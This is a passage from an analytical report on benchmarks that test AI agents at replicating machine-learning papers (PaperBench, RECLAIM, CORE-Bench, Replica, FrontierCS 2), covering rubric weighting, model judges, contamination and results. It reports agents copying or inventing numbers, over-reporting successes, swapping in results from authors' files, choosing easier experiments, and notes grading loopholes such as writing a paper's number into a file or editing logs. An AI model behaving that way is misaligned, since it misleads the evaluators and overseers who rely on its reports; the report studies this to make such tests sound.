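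There is also evidence that compute for experiments is scarce, which would be odd if nearly all useful tests were tiny. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Quadrupling research compute while labour stays the same would make progress about 1.9 times as fast, though this estimate depends on assumed exponents. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, and that such purchases explain much of the acceleration METR measured. The argument concerns total compute, so it would apply equally to a few large experiments or many small ones.

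Anthropic's compute budget is large enough to fund both small grants and much larger experiments. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that presumably went to serving customers and training models, but even 1% would buy about 520,000 grants of 96 H100-hours, or several hundred experiments that each use a thousand times as much compute.

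Outsiders can't yet tell which of these is closer to the truth. METR had unusual access, but it notes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, partly to avoid helping competitors. However, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three measurements the company wants the public to have, including how it allocates its compute. For a benchmark builder, the most useful version of that measurement would show how many experiments a lab runs at each size and what share of its research compute they use.

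Even without that information, "small" has to be defined with a number. An experiment that uses a thousandth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run is small by a lab's standards, yet it needs about 70,000 H100-hours, or 730 times RECLAIM's largest grant. The cap probably allows first tests of many ideas, debugging, and analysis of finished models. It rules out most later tests of whether an idea still works in larger models.

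A builder could test part of that skill without raising the cap. Many papers report results for models of several sizes. The builder could remove the largest model's result from such a paper, give the agent enough compute to train the smaller models, and ask it to predict the missing number. The builder would already know the answer, and the agent would have to decide which small runs are worth doing and how far to trust them.

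## Fixing the target and grading the attempt

A task builder needs a way to grade an agent's attempt. PaperBench (Starace et al.) grades many small parts of the attempt and adds up the credit. RECLAIM (Salunkhe et al.) fixes one result in advance and checks whether the agent obtained it. An attempt that earns most of the credit under the first method can fail under the second.

### How a rubric becomes a score

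A PaperBench rubric starts from the statement that the agent has replicated the paper's core contributions. Its writers split this into smaller and smaller criteria until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The judge marks each of these final criteria, called leaves, as passed or failed.

Each leaf is one of three kinds of criterion. A code development criterion is met if the agent's source code appears to implement something correctly. An execution criterion is met if a particular step took place when the graders ran the agent's script on a fresh machine. A result match criterion is met if the output of that run agrees with the paper. The result can be a comparison instead of a number, for example that removing one component of a method lowers its average score in every setup.

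Result criteria alone would be enough to define a replication, but Starace and colleagues added execution and code criteria so that agents could earn credit for partial progress. An agent that submits no script still gets zero for every execution and result criterion, however good its code is.

Every item in the tree has a weight that reflects its importance relative to the other items under the same parent. If those items have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and scores s₁, s₂ and so on, then

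parent's score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each leaf scores 1 or 0. Applying the formula level by level from the leaves up gives the score for the whole paper. The benchmark score is the plain average over the 20 papers.

Here is a small invented rubric for SharpZO, the prompt tuning method from the earlier example. Suppose an agent writes all the code correctly but chooses a poor step size μ. Its SharpZO run reaches 74.6% accuracy on EuroSAT instead of the published 79.42%, and its run of the rival method ZIP reaches 72%.

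| Branch (weight) | Leaf (weight) | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Code development (3) | First-stage search (1) | Yes |
| | Slope estimate from two forward passes (1) | Yes |
| | Masking of some components (1) | Yes |
| Execution (2) | SharpZO trained and tested on EuroSAT (1) | Yes |
| | ZIP trained and tested on EuroSAT (1) | Yes |
| Result match (1) | Accuracy close to 79.42% (3) | No |
| | SharpZO beats ZIP (1) | Yes |

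The first two branches score 1. The result branch scores (3 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.25, so the whole attempt scores

(3 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.25) / 6 = 87.5%

The agent missed the paper's main number and lost only 12.5 points.

### Why a count of leaves is not a weight

The 20 PaperBench rubrics contain 8,316 leaves, of which 3,674 are for code development, 4,076 for execution and 566 for matching results. Only 6.8% of the leaves therefore check a result, but results don't necessarily make up 6.8% of the score.

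In the SharpZO rubric, the comparison with ZIP is one of seven leaves, or 14% by count, but it is worth 1/6 × 1/4, or about 4% of the score. If the rubric's writer split the two execution leaves into 200, one for each combination of method, dataset and random seed, the result leaves would be a tiny share of all leaves, but the result branch would still be worth a sixth of the score.

In PaperBench, for example, the rubric for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations contains 1,815 execution leaves, 45% of the benchmark's total. But the paper contributes a twentieth of the final average, the same as a paper whose rubric has 69 leaves of all types.

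### The judge and the cost of a rubric

Starace and colleagues found that grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so they used a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini. The judge grades each leaf separately and costs about $66 per attempt. They estimated that a human expert would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

To test the judge, they graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the marks. The judge reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and random marking gets 0.49. F1 combines precision P, the share of the judge's passes that people also passed, with recall R, the share of people's passes that the judge also passed:

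F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The judge did best on result leaves, with an F1 of 0.94, followed by execution at 0.82 and code development at 0.72. This order makes sense, since comparing a number with a table is easier than deciding from reading alone whether a program is correct. But agents earn most of their points on code, where the judge is least reliable. Random errors will partly cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but a tendency to pass code that merely looks right would raise every agent's score.

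The rerun on a fresh machine prevents some cheating. For result leaves, the judge receives only data files that changed after the rerun began, so an agent gains nothing by leaving a finished table in its folder. A program that writes the paper's reported number into a new file could still pass this check, because the judge doesn't receive the source code when it grades a result leaf. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out loopholes.

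Writing the rubrics took more effort than anything else in the benchmark. Each one took weeks, it was hard to train other people to write them well, and the models of early 2025 could not produce reliable ones from start to finish. Starace and colleagues also note that a paper could have many other equally valid rubrics. An agent's score therefore depends partly on how one group of people chose to divide and weight the work.

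The cost of grading could be easier to cut than the cost of writing rubrics. In a preliminary test on one attempt, the judge graded whole branches at the third level of the rubric tree instead of individual leaves. This reduced the grading cost to a tenth and changed the score only slightly, but Starace and colleagues also saw cases where it worked badly.

### What PaperBench scores have shown

Starace and colleagues published the first scores in April 2025. Each agent had three attempts at each paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, averaged 21.0% in the main setup, OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. All except Claude often stopped early, with a message that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve.

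PaperBench also tested a second scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. This one removed the option to stop and prompted the model to take one step at a time. With it, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%, reversing their order, so a PaperBench score depends on both the model and its scaffold.

The human baseline came from eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were working towards one. They worked part-time and made three independent attempts at each of four papers. Starace and colleagues assigned each person to the papers that person felt most confident about. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers where that attempt reached 48 hours of work, people averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and people overtook it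 after about 24 hours.

This comparison favours the humans, because it uses the best score from three people on papers that suited them, while o1's results are averages over repeated runs. The humans could also use AI assistants. A typical doctoral student working on a randomly chosen paper would probably have scored less than 41.4%.

The scores by kind of criterion are more informative than the totals:

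| Attempt | Code development | Execution | Result match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main setup, 20 papers | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, unable to stop early, 20 papers | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Best human attempts, 3 papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

Nearly all of the agents' credit came from code. Even the best human attempts met only 8.9% of the result criteria by weight, so the 41.4% score does not mean people replicated two fifths of the papers' results.

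The table also allows a rough estimate of the hidden weights. For Claude's scores to average 21.0%, the code leaves would need to hold nearly 60% of the weight. The human scores imply between 40% and 51% for their three papers. These estimates are inexact because the weights differ from paper to paper, and they don't show how much of the remaining weight belongs to results. A builder could remove the uncertainty by publishing the total weight of each kind of criterion, and ideally the separate scores with every headline figure.

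These models are now old. OpenAI has used PaperBench in several system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of a new model. It reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beat all of OpenAI's earlier models, that GPT-5.2 came within one percentage point of that result, and that GPT-5.2-Codex then set a new high. OpenAI has released newer models since.

The scores in these cards aren't comparable with the 21.0% from 2025, because OpenAI used only the ten of the 20 papers that needed less than 10 GB of external data and didn't let the agents browse the web. The choice of papers can affect scores a great deal. In 2025, Claude averaged 41% on one paper about statistical inference and 5% on one about reinforcement learning. Scores also varied between attempts at the same paper. With the second scaffold, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% on the inference paper.

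### One result and an audit

RECLAIM's targets are not equally strict. The agent has to match a number for 62 of the 100 papers, including SharpZO, beat a stated baseline for another 21, and clear a threshold for 14. Beating a baseline can be much easier than matching a number, or harder if the method's advantage is small.

The default tolerance of 5% is also stricter for some targets than for others. One target is a 98.6% success rate. A result of 93.7% would fall within 5% of that, although it means 4.5 times as many failures. A builder could instead base each tolerance on how much the result varies between runs, but this would require repeated runs.

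The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gives each attempt a whole-number score from 0 to 10. It treats the claims in the agent's report as unverified and checks them against the run's files. If the evidence is unclear, it can write a program to recalculate the result from saved outputs.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 8–10 | Reproduced, with at most minor caveats |
| 6–7 | Partial: usually the right experiment, but a result outside the tolerance |
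| 2–5 | Not reproduced, from code that failed early to an honest result far from the target |
| 1 | No evidence that the agent ran anything, or too little to grade |
| 0 | Copied or invented numbers, or another break of integrity |

An attempt that includes a number copied from the paper scores zero, even if the rest is sound. The judge reports the violation and a fixed program sets the score, so the judge can't reduce the penalty. Fifty-five runs scored zero for integrity violations.

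Agents' own reports would have been a poor substitute for the audit. They reported 128 successes in the 400 attempts, but the judge confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, of which the judge confirmed ten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, listing 19 when the judge confirmed 27.

The audit itself has a weakness, because agents can edit the folder that holds the logs and Salunkhe and colleagues added no check to detect such edits. They rely on the judge to identify inconsistent evidence.

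Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's "reproduced" verdicts agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82. If the people had also passed 73 runs, they and the judge would have agreed on about 60 of them, and each side would have passed about 13 that the other did not. Only one person graded each run, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed.

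This is almost the same F1 as in PaperBench, but a wrong verdict in RECLAIM can turn a failure into a success, while a wrong mark in PaperBench usually changes one leaf among many. The best agent on papers without code had only five successes, so two wrong verdicts would change its success rate noticeably.

### The same attempt graded both ways

The invented SharpZO attempt, which scored 87.5% on the rubric, would fail in RECLAIM. Its accuracy of 74.6% is below the 75.4% minimum that the tolerance allows, so the judge could give it a score of at most 7. In the reproduction rate, it would count the same as an attempt that never produced a number.

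Conversely, suppose another agent writes only what it needs for EuroSAT and gets 79%. It passes the single target but would probably score quite low on a rubric for the whole SharpZO paper, which would also cover the other ten datasets, the other versions of CLIP and the comparisons with rival methods.

An agent can earn a high rubric score by doing much of the work without obtaining the result, or pass a single target while leaving most of the work undone. The single target seems more useful for judging whether an agent's findings can be trusted. A rubric is better for seeing progress among agents that rarely finish. RECLAIM's 0–10 scale also shows some of that progress, but only for one experiment per paper.

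### RECLAIM's results by tier

Salunkhe and colleagues published their results in September 2026. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so the rates below don't show what the strongest agents can do. Each agent had one attempt per paper.

| Agent | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33) | Reimplement (33) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 26% | 27% | 15% | 23% |
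| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10% |

The best rates in the three tiers, 41%, 27% and 15%, are quite uncertain. The 41% is 14 of 34 papers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 58%, and the interval for the 15% is about 7% to 31%.

Every agent did worst without code. The effect of missing weights was less clear. DeepSeek's rate fell from 41% in the Run tier to 27% in the Retrain tier, but chance could explain the difference, and the other three agents did slightly better in the Retrain tier.

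Agents differed more in how far they got than in how often they fully reproduced a paper. In the Retrain tier, Muse Spark scored at least 6 on 23 of 33 papers and MiniMax on nine. Muse Spark fully reproduced nine papers and MiniMax five, so counting only full reproductions would hide most of the difference between them.

### How attempts failed

A language model read the record of each run and assigned the run one main outcome or cause of failure. A run can go wrong in several ways, so these counts include only the main problem.

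| Main outcome or failure | Runs out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment, result outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced | 72 |
| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper | 63 |
| Ran a different experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong model, dataset or other artifact | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Got stuck installing or building software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
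| Reported a number that came with the authors' code | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The table has 72 reproductions and not 73 because one run that passed the audit has a different label.

An early mistake can ruin the rest of an attempt if the agent doesn't fix it. MiniMax rebuilt a paper's baseline method and got 54.2% accuracy, where the paper reports 61.4%. The gap was a clear sign that the rebuilt code was wrong, but the agent kept building on it, and its version of the full method reached 40.8% against a target of 65.9%. The two weakest agents made this kind of mistake in 43 runs and the two strongest in 20, so it may mostly disappear as models improve.

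Measuring the wrong artifact was about as common among the strong agents, with 21 runs against 17. It happened most often in the Run tier, where there are more released files to confuse. For seven papers, a released model's description or settings file gives a different setting from the paper, so an agent that relies on the file can measure the wrong thing even when everything runs without errors.

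Sometimes an agent knowingly chose an easier experiment. DeepSeek, working on a paper about circuits inside language models, decided before writing any code to use a different method from the one in the target because it was "the cleanest to implement", and it never measured the target. In the nine runs near the bottom of the table, an agent got a number that missed the target, found a better one in the authors' files and reported that instead. A grader can catch this only by tracing the reported number to its source.

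Software failures partly reflect the builders' choice of machines. MiniMax got stuck on software in eight Run-tier attempts, five of them because packages had no ready-made version for the cluster's processors. Some of those five might have gone further on more common hardware. DeepSeek had the same problem and solved it on one paper by building the package from source. On another, it wrote a replacement without checking it, and the judge disqualified the run.

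Agents ran the authors' own main program in at least 58 of the 73 successes (79%), compared with 54% of the labelled failures. When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they first tested it against a figure in the paper. These habits may not have caused the successes, since papers with a working main program may be easier to replicate.

### When a faithful run misses

The largest group in the table is the hardest to interpret. In 76 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment with sound evidence but got a result outside the tolerance. The agent may have made a small mistake that the judge overlooked, or an unlucky random seed or different hardware may have changed the result. The paper may also leave out a setting or report an unusually good run.

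Salunkhe and colleagues did not have a person reproduce the papers on the same cluster, so they can't separate these causes. Excluding all 76 runs as unfair tests would raise the overall reproduction rate from 18% to 23%, and counting them all as successes would raise it to 37%. The true effect of unfair targets is probably smaller than either change, because some of the misses must be the agents' own mistakes.

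Repeating the agent's run with new random seeds would show whether the result missed the target by chance. If the new results were just as far off, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be the agent, the hardware or the paper.

A builder could learn more by running the authors' code on the benchmark's own machines. Suppose ten such runs for SharpZO gave between 77% and 81%. An agent that got 74.6% would then almost certainly have done something differently from the authors. If the ten runs ranged from 73% to 78%, the agent might have done everything correctly and still failed. If none got above 74%, the target would be out of reach on those machines, because of either the hardware or the paper. Of the 76 runs, 61 concern papers with public code, so a builder could check most of them this way. For the other 15, someone would have to reimplement the method and might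 make mistakes too.

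## Keeping tasks valid after models have seen the papers

A task made from a published paper tends to get easier over time, because companies train language models on text and code from the web, which can include the paper, its code and later writing about them. This is called contamination, and it makes a score overstate how well an agent would do on a paper that was new to the model.

How much a model's memory of a paper matters depends on what the task builder withholds. In RECLAIM the agent is given the target result, so a model gains nothing by remembering that SharpZO reached 79.42% on EuroSAT. Remembering SharpZO's code would help a lot in a benchmark that withholds code, such as PaperBench. Kim and colleagues removed the numerical results from the papers in AutoExperiment, so a model that remembers those results could report them without running the experiments.

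Later discussion of a paper may help a model even more than the paper itself, because it can contain details the paper leaves out. GitHub issues describe settings that fail and ways to fix them. The logbooks from the open challenge on ICML 2026 papers would be close to worked solutions for a model trained on them.

The evidence that exposure raises scores is indirect. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had agents recreate figures from papers published between 1990 and 2026, and every agent did worse on the newer ones. They suspect this is because training data contains less about recent papers and because recent experiments need more compute, but their results don't separate the two explanations.

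A builder could estimate the effect with two models. Suppose model A's training data ends before 2025 and model B's a year later, and both attempt papers from 2024 and 2025. With invented scores:

| | 2024 papers | 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (has seen only the 2024 papers) | 40% | 25% |
| Model B (has seen both) | 50% | 42% |

Model B scores 10 points higher than the other model on papers that both have seen, and 17 points higher on papers that only B has seen. The extra 7 points would be the estimated effect of having seen the papers, provided that B's general improvement helps equally with both years' papers.

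### Defences and their gaps

PaperBench bars agents from looking up the authors' code during a run, but this rule doesn't affect what the model learned in training.

Agents with web access may also search for the answer. Nadgir and colleagues describe a CORE-Bench run in which GPT-5.4 found the data folder empty because of broken links. It searched the web for the paper's reported results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a result from the wrong experiment. The grader marked it wrong, but if the agent had copied the right number, it might well have passed. A builder can cut off internet access, but then has to supply every package and dataset in advance, and installing software is part of what many of these tasks are meant to test.

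Using papers newer than the model is a more direct way to avoid testing it on papers it trained on. Falck and colleagues cite January 2026 as the end of Claude Opus 4.8's training data. The NeurIPS 2025 papers in RECLAIM are older than that. Many ICML 2026 papers are probably newer, since the deadline was January 28, but some authors post a preprint well before they submit, so the builder has to check when each paper first became public. This protection lasts only until the next model appears, and a fair comparison of two models needs papers newer than both.

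When papers have no public code, like those in RECLAIM's Reimplement tier, the authors' code can't have leaked into training data. The training data can still include the paper itself or someone else's implementation, and the authors may release their code later. Without code, it is also harder for a builder to confirm that the target can be reached.

Builders can also replace the tasks regularly, as Salunkhe and colleagues intend for RECLAIM. Terminal-Bench's builders plan regular releases of their science benchmark that add tasks and retire those that agents have saturated. They calibrated the first release against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores are hard to compare between releases, though. If builders keep removing the tasks that the best models can do, those models will keep scoring low however much they improve. Running a few of the same models on both releases would show how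 much harder the new tasks are, as long as the old models are still available. Rebuilding also takes a lot of work when each task needs a hand-written rubric, as in PaperBench.

Another option is to change the question. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write 20 variants of tasks from ten papers, half with a different dataset and half with a different claim. A model can't remember an unpublished result, but these variants also have no known right answer, and Falck and colleagues had not checked their judge against human opinion on such tasks.

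### How agents solved CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench lasted little more than a year as a test of accuracy. In their 2024 paper, Siegel and colleagues reported that the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and a scaffold called CORE-Agent, solved 21% of tasks at the hardest level.

By November 2025 the best models were doing somewhat better. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run from Princeton, tests many models on the same benchmarks. Its page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists the model's scores as 42% with CORE-Agent and 33% with a general-purpose scaffold.

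Then Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the leaderboard team, tried the same model with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It scored 78%, solving 35 of 45 tasks, up from 19, according to the leaderboard's page on *Claude Code*. The run cost $87, compared with $169 before. Correcting grading errors by hand raised the score to 95%, according to Aigazine. On December 3, 2025, Sayash Kapoor, who helped build CORE-Bench, declared the benchmark solved in a post collected on the leaderboard's *Insights* page. His team had spent three days checking Carlini's results, as he explains in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

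The score more than doubled in about a week with no change in the model. Roughly two thirds of the rise came from changes to the scaffold and the rest from changes to the grading. The original 42% was far below what Opus 4.5 could do.

The scaffold didn't help every model equally. With Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.1 also scored 42%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62%.

### Errors and shortcuts in the solved benchmark

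A benchmark's builders often replace it with a harder one when top scores approach 100%. Nadgir and colleagues argued in June 2026 that a saturated benchmark can still be informative, using CORE-Bench as their example. They had language models search the agents' logs for suspicious steps, then manually read the logs of every failed or flagged task.

Of the 15 tasks with errors, seven had grading faults, such as rejecting an unrounded number because the stored answer was rounded. Four were unsolvable, and three had unclear or mistaken questions. The remaining task had a wrong stored answer, which was the lowest value on a graph's vertical axis when the question asked for the highest.

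The shortcuts let an agent answer without reproducing the paper. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a standard order. Another asked how many counter-arguments about methods some studies' original authors had offered, and an agent could count them in a data file with one command. Neither shortcut requires memory of the paper, so even a benchmark made only of new papers could contain such shortcuts.

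The table puts some results from the corrected benchmark, version 1.1, next to the original ones.

| Model and scaffold | Original, hardest level (45 tasks) | Version 1.1 (39 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, CORE-Agent | 21% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent | 42% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 78%, or 95% after regrading | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent | | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, CORE-Agent | | 51% |
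| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI (OpenAI's own coding tool) | | 95% |

Removing the shortcuts did not bring the scores back down. Opus 4.5's scores with the two scaffolds differ by 8 points on version 1.1, down from 36, but the tasks and the grading changed, and the scaffolds' settings may have too.

CORE-Agent has both the highest and the lowest score on version 1.1 in the table, so it is hard to judge a scaffold without knowing which model it was used with. With GPT-5.4, CORE-Agent got its answers from an image of a graph in 56% of runs. Codex CLI did this in 1% of runs and usually took the numbers from the program's text output. Reading the image worked well after a clean run, but much less well when the agent had given up on the paper's code. Across scaffolds, agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired a specific fault and 68% of the time when they rewrote the code from scratch.

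Even a software update to the scaffold can change a model's accuracy. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one, which stopped sooner and ran fewer commands. Builders who want to compare models over time therefore have to record the exact scaffold version.

### Tasks from other fields

A benchmark that developers have studied for a year may also reward agents tuned to its quirks. To test for this, Nadgir and colleagues used their second set of 19 tasks: ten from engineering, five from physics, and two each from economics and computer science. Twelve Codex CLI agents each solved 16 to 19 of them (84% to 100%). The differences are too small to rank the agents.

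These results suggest that the skill carries over to other fields. They are weaker evidence about contamination, because the new tasks also use published research and the agents had full access to the web. The scores may also be slightly too high, because Nadgir and colleagues chose the last tasks to remove by examining failures in 12 Codex CLI runs, which seem to be the same runs they report. Examining only failures reveals tasks that wrongly count against the agents but misses tasks that agents passed for the wrong reason.

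### How much agents help people

High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that an agent saves anyone time. Nadgir and colleagues therefore ran a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, half from machine learning and half from social science. Five people with master's degrees in data science each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, using an agent for five of the papers and working without one for the other five. The agent was GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. Without it, participants could search the web but couldn't use AI. Every session had a three-hour limit.

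Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it, after adjusting for differences between people and papers. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent hit the time limit and none of the 25 with it did. In 19 of the sessions with the agent, it did all the work once someone had started it, so the experiment mostly compared unaided people to an agent working alone.

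The experiment measured speed and did not verify that the results were correct. The five participants also co-wrote the paper and knew when they had the agent. The machine learning papers had all won awards and dated from 2015 to 2024, so GPT-5.4's training data probably included many of them. The agent might save less time on code that nobody has discussed online.

### When replication becomes a training goal

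Contamination is usually accidental, but Falck and colleagues at the company Inherent deliberately trained a model on replication. They built Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. For each task, they hid one of a paper's results figures and gave the agent an hour and a seventh of an H200 chip to recreate it. If the full experiment didn't fit within those limits, the agent had to run a faithful smaller version.

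Replica takes little human work to extend because language models do most of the construction. Gemini 2.5 Pro finds the figures and hides them, and Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the hidden figure. People only need to remove bad tasks. GPT-5.5 then judges each attempt on visual match, support for the paper's claim, fidelity of the experiment, use of compute and honesty.

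Falck and colleagues used 242 tasks from machine learning papers to train Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. At each training step, the model attempted ten tasks eight times each. The judge scored every attempt three times, and training made the decisions in better-than-average attempts more likely. The judge also estimated how much each turn had contributed, so a good decision late in a run received more credit than the routine steps before it.

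The resulting agent, Faraday, scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of 68 held-out tasks, which came from papers applying AI to the natural sciences. Its average score on these tasks was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. On the machine learning tasks used for training, it beat both models 73% of the time.

However, Faraday could delegate coding to GPT-5.5, so the comparison is between GPT-5.5 working alone and GPT-5.5 under a small trained supervisor. The training clearly mattered, since the untrained Qwen model with the same coding help did worst of all the agents. Automatically rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds barely narrowed its gap with Faraday.

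The logs show what the supervisor added in two tasks. One required training a small network to produce a regular rhythm. When training failed, the coding tool tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. The other task involved an agent that learns skills in a video game. In its best run, Claude wrote the skills itself, while Faraday had its agent learn them.

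### What a score means after such training

A higher score can mean a model has become better at research, at this kind of task, or at satisfying this kind of judge. The last possibility is a real concern because Faraday trained on scores from the same judging system that was later used to compare it with Claude and GPT-5.5.

Falck and colleagues checked the judge against 20 people who held doctorates or were working towards them. Agreement between the judge and the people, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.19. If there were no ties, this means they ranked about 60% of pairs in the same order, where guessing would give 50%. Two people agreed with each other on only 65%. These tasks were unusually contentious, because Falck and colleagues chose those on which their judge disagreed most with a simpler one. In a separate check of 41 Faraday attempts that the judge had rated far above those of both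 rivals, people preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29. That supports the judge when its ratings differ widely, but doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday on average.

The 68 test tasks are also "held-out" only in the sense that Faraday was not trained on them. They come from famous papers, some more than ten years old, that were surely in the original training data of Qwen and GPT-5.5.

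Some evidence suggests a broader skill. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 variants with a changed dataset or claim, and higher than Claude on five of eight tasks with much more compute. But all of these tasks required a figure based on a paper, and the same kind of judge graded them. Tasks of another form or a panel of human graders would be a stronger test.

Training a model on replication tasks can give it a real ability to replicate papers, but it makes the model's score a less reliable sign of other research skills. Those skills may go together with replication in models that nobody trained for it, but direct practice can improve replication without improving the rest. Keeping the test papers secret doesn't prevent such practice, since developers can make training tasks from thousands of other papers. The builder can ask developers whether they trained on replication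 tasks and report the answer next to the score.

### Beating the authors' code

Contamination matters less if an agent can't succeed just by repeating the published work. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built 47 of the 48 tasks in *FrontierCS 2*, a benchmark led from the University of California, Berkeley, by taking the code released with a paper, deleting the part that implements the paper's main contribution, and asking the agent to write something better. The tasks cover 13 areas of computer science, including databases, cryptography and robotics.

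One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method that speeds up video generation by calculating some parts of a slow step exactly and estimating the rest. The agent gets the code with the central functions empty. To pass, its version must stay close to the paper's code on three measures of image quality and run in at most 96% of the time that code takes, so submitting the paper's code would fail.

The agent has five hours and no internet access. It can submit versions along the way and get scores on practice tests. At the end it chooses one version, which has to beat the authors' code on every measure in every final test, including tests with data the agent has never seen.

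Claude Opus 5.5 passed the most tasks, 28 of 48 (58%). Each agent tried each task once, so the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 71%. All 12 agents in the October 2026 paper failed the same 16 tasks. According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, the leaderboard had grown to 20 models by December. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 passed 26 tasks each. Attempts by the top models cost roughly $17 to $40 per task.

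Memorization can still help, because a model that can reproduce the deleted code starts with a working solution and only has to improve it. The model may also have seen a later paper that improved on the method. Mang and colleagues keep more than 100 further tasks private, which hides the tests and thresholds, but the papers behind them are still public.

Treating the published result as a floor also makes failures harder to interpret. In an ordinary replication task, the authors report having reached the target. The thresholds in the 16 unsolved FrontierCS 2 tasks may never have been reached, and some may be impossible. On SVG-EAR, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced videos faster than the authors' code on every clip and with better average quality, but it failed because two clips fell short on image quality.

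Passing attempts can also differ in ways the score doesn't show. One task concerns private information retrieval, which lets a user read a database entry without the server learning which one. In the paper's design, the server sends many extra values with each reply, because asking for only the one needed would reveal an earlier request. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced them with two checksums, from which the user can work out the missing value. Faisal reports that this cut the data sent per lookup by 27%, far more than any other passing attempt did. The benchmark gave it the same pass as the others, and Mang and colleagues noticed the idea only when they read the code.

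Scoring can leave out other drawbacks entirely. In a task about a circuit that decides which network packet to send next, Claude Opus 5.5 got the highest score with the fastest design. On the largest test, that design also needed the most circuitry of any that passed, but the amount of circuitry didn't affect the score.

A pass is more impressive the harder the authors had tried to optimise their code. Researchers often stop optimising once their code shows that an idea works, so an agent may be able to gain a few per cent by careful engineering. The task also shows the agent which part of the program to change and that a worthwhile improvement was once possible there.

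Google researchers also use published results as the baseline to beat. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that their agent beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems from recent papers, by an average of 25%. That is a higher success rate than Claude's 58%, but the tasks differ and FrontierCS 2 has an unusually strict rule for passing. Most attempts on it that scored better overall than the authors' code still missed at least one threshold.

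Both projects need a clear measure of improvement, such as speed or accuracy. SharpZO would qualify, because a builder could ask for more than 79.42% on EuroSAT without extra compute. A paper that explains why a method fails, or what happens inside a trained model, often has no such number to beat. To cover that research, a builder still needs tasks in which the published finding is the answer.

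## Reading a score as evidence about work in a frontier lab

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best overall agent in RECLAIM, reproduced 27 of 100 papers from one conference. The safety frameworks that Starace and colleagues hoped to inform concern how much research an agent could do inside a frontier lab. Inferring this from a reproduction score takes three steps, and there is less evidence for each successive step.

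### From a set of papers to a lab

A reader can conclude that the agent would reproduce about 27% of NeurIPS 2025 papers only by assuming that the chosen papers are about as hard as the papers they represent. That is doubtful for RECLAIM, where Salunkhe and colleagues took the cheapest papers first within each compute band. It is more doubtful for PaperBench, which used only spotlights and orals and filtered papers by their authors' affiliations. A builder could easily test the assumption by drawing 30 of the skipped papers at random and running the same agents on them.

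The next step is to generalize from NeurIPS 2025, which is one venue in one year, to all published research. That includes other conferences, journals, preprints that are never submitted anywhere, and the technical reports that companies release with their models. Doing so assumes that an agent does about as well on all of these. That seems reasonable for ICML and ICLR, and rebuilding RECLAIM from their papers would test it. It seems less reasonable for technical reports, since some describe training runs that no outsider could afford to repeat.

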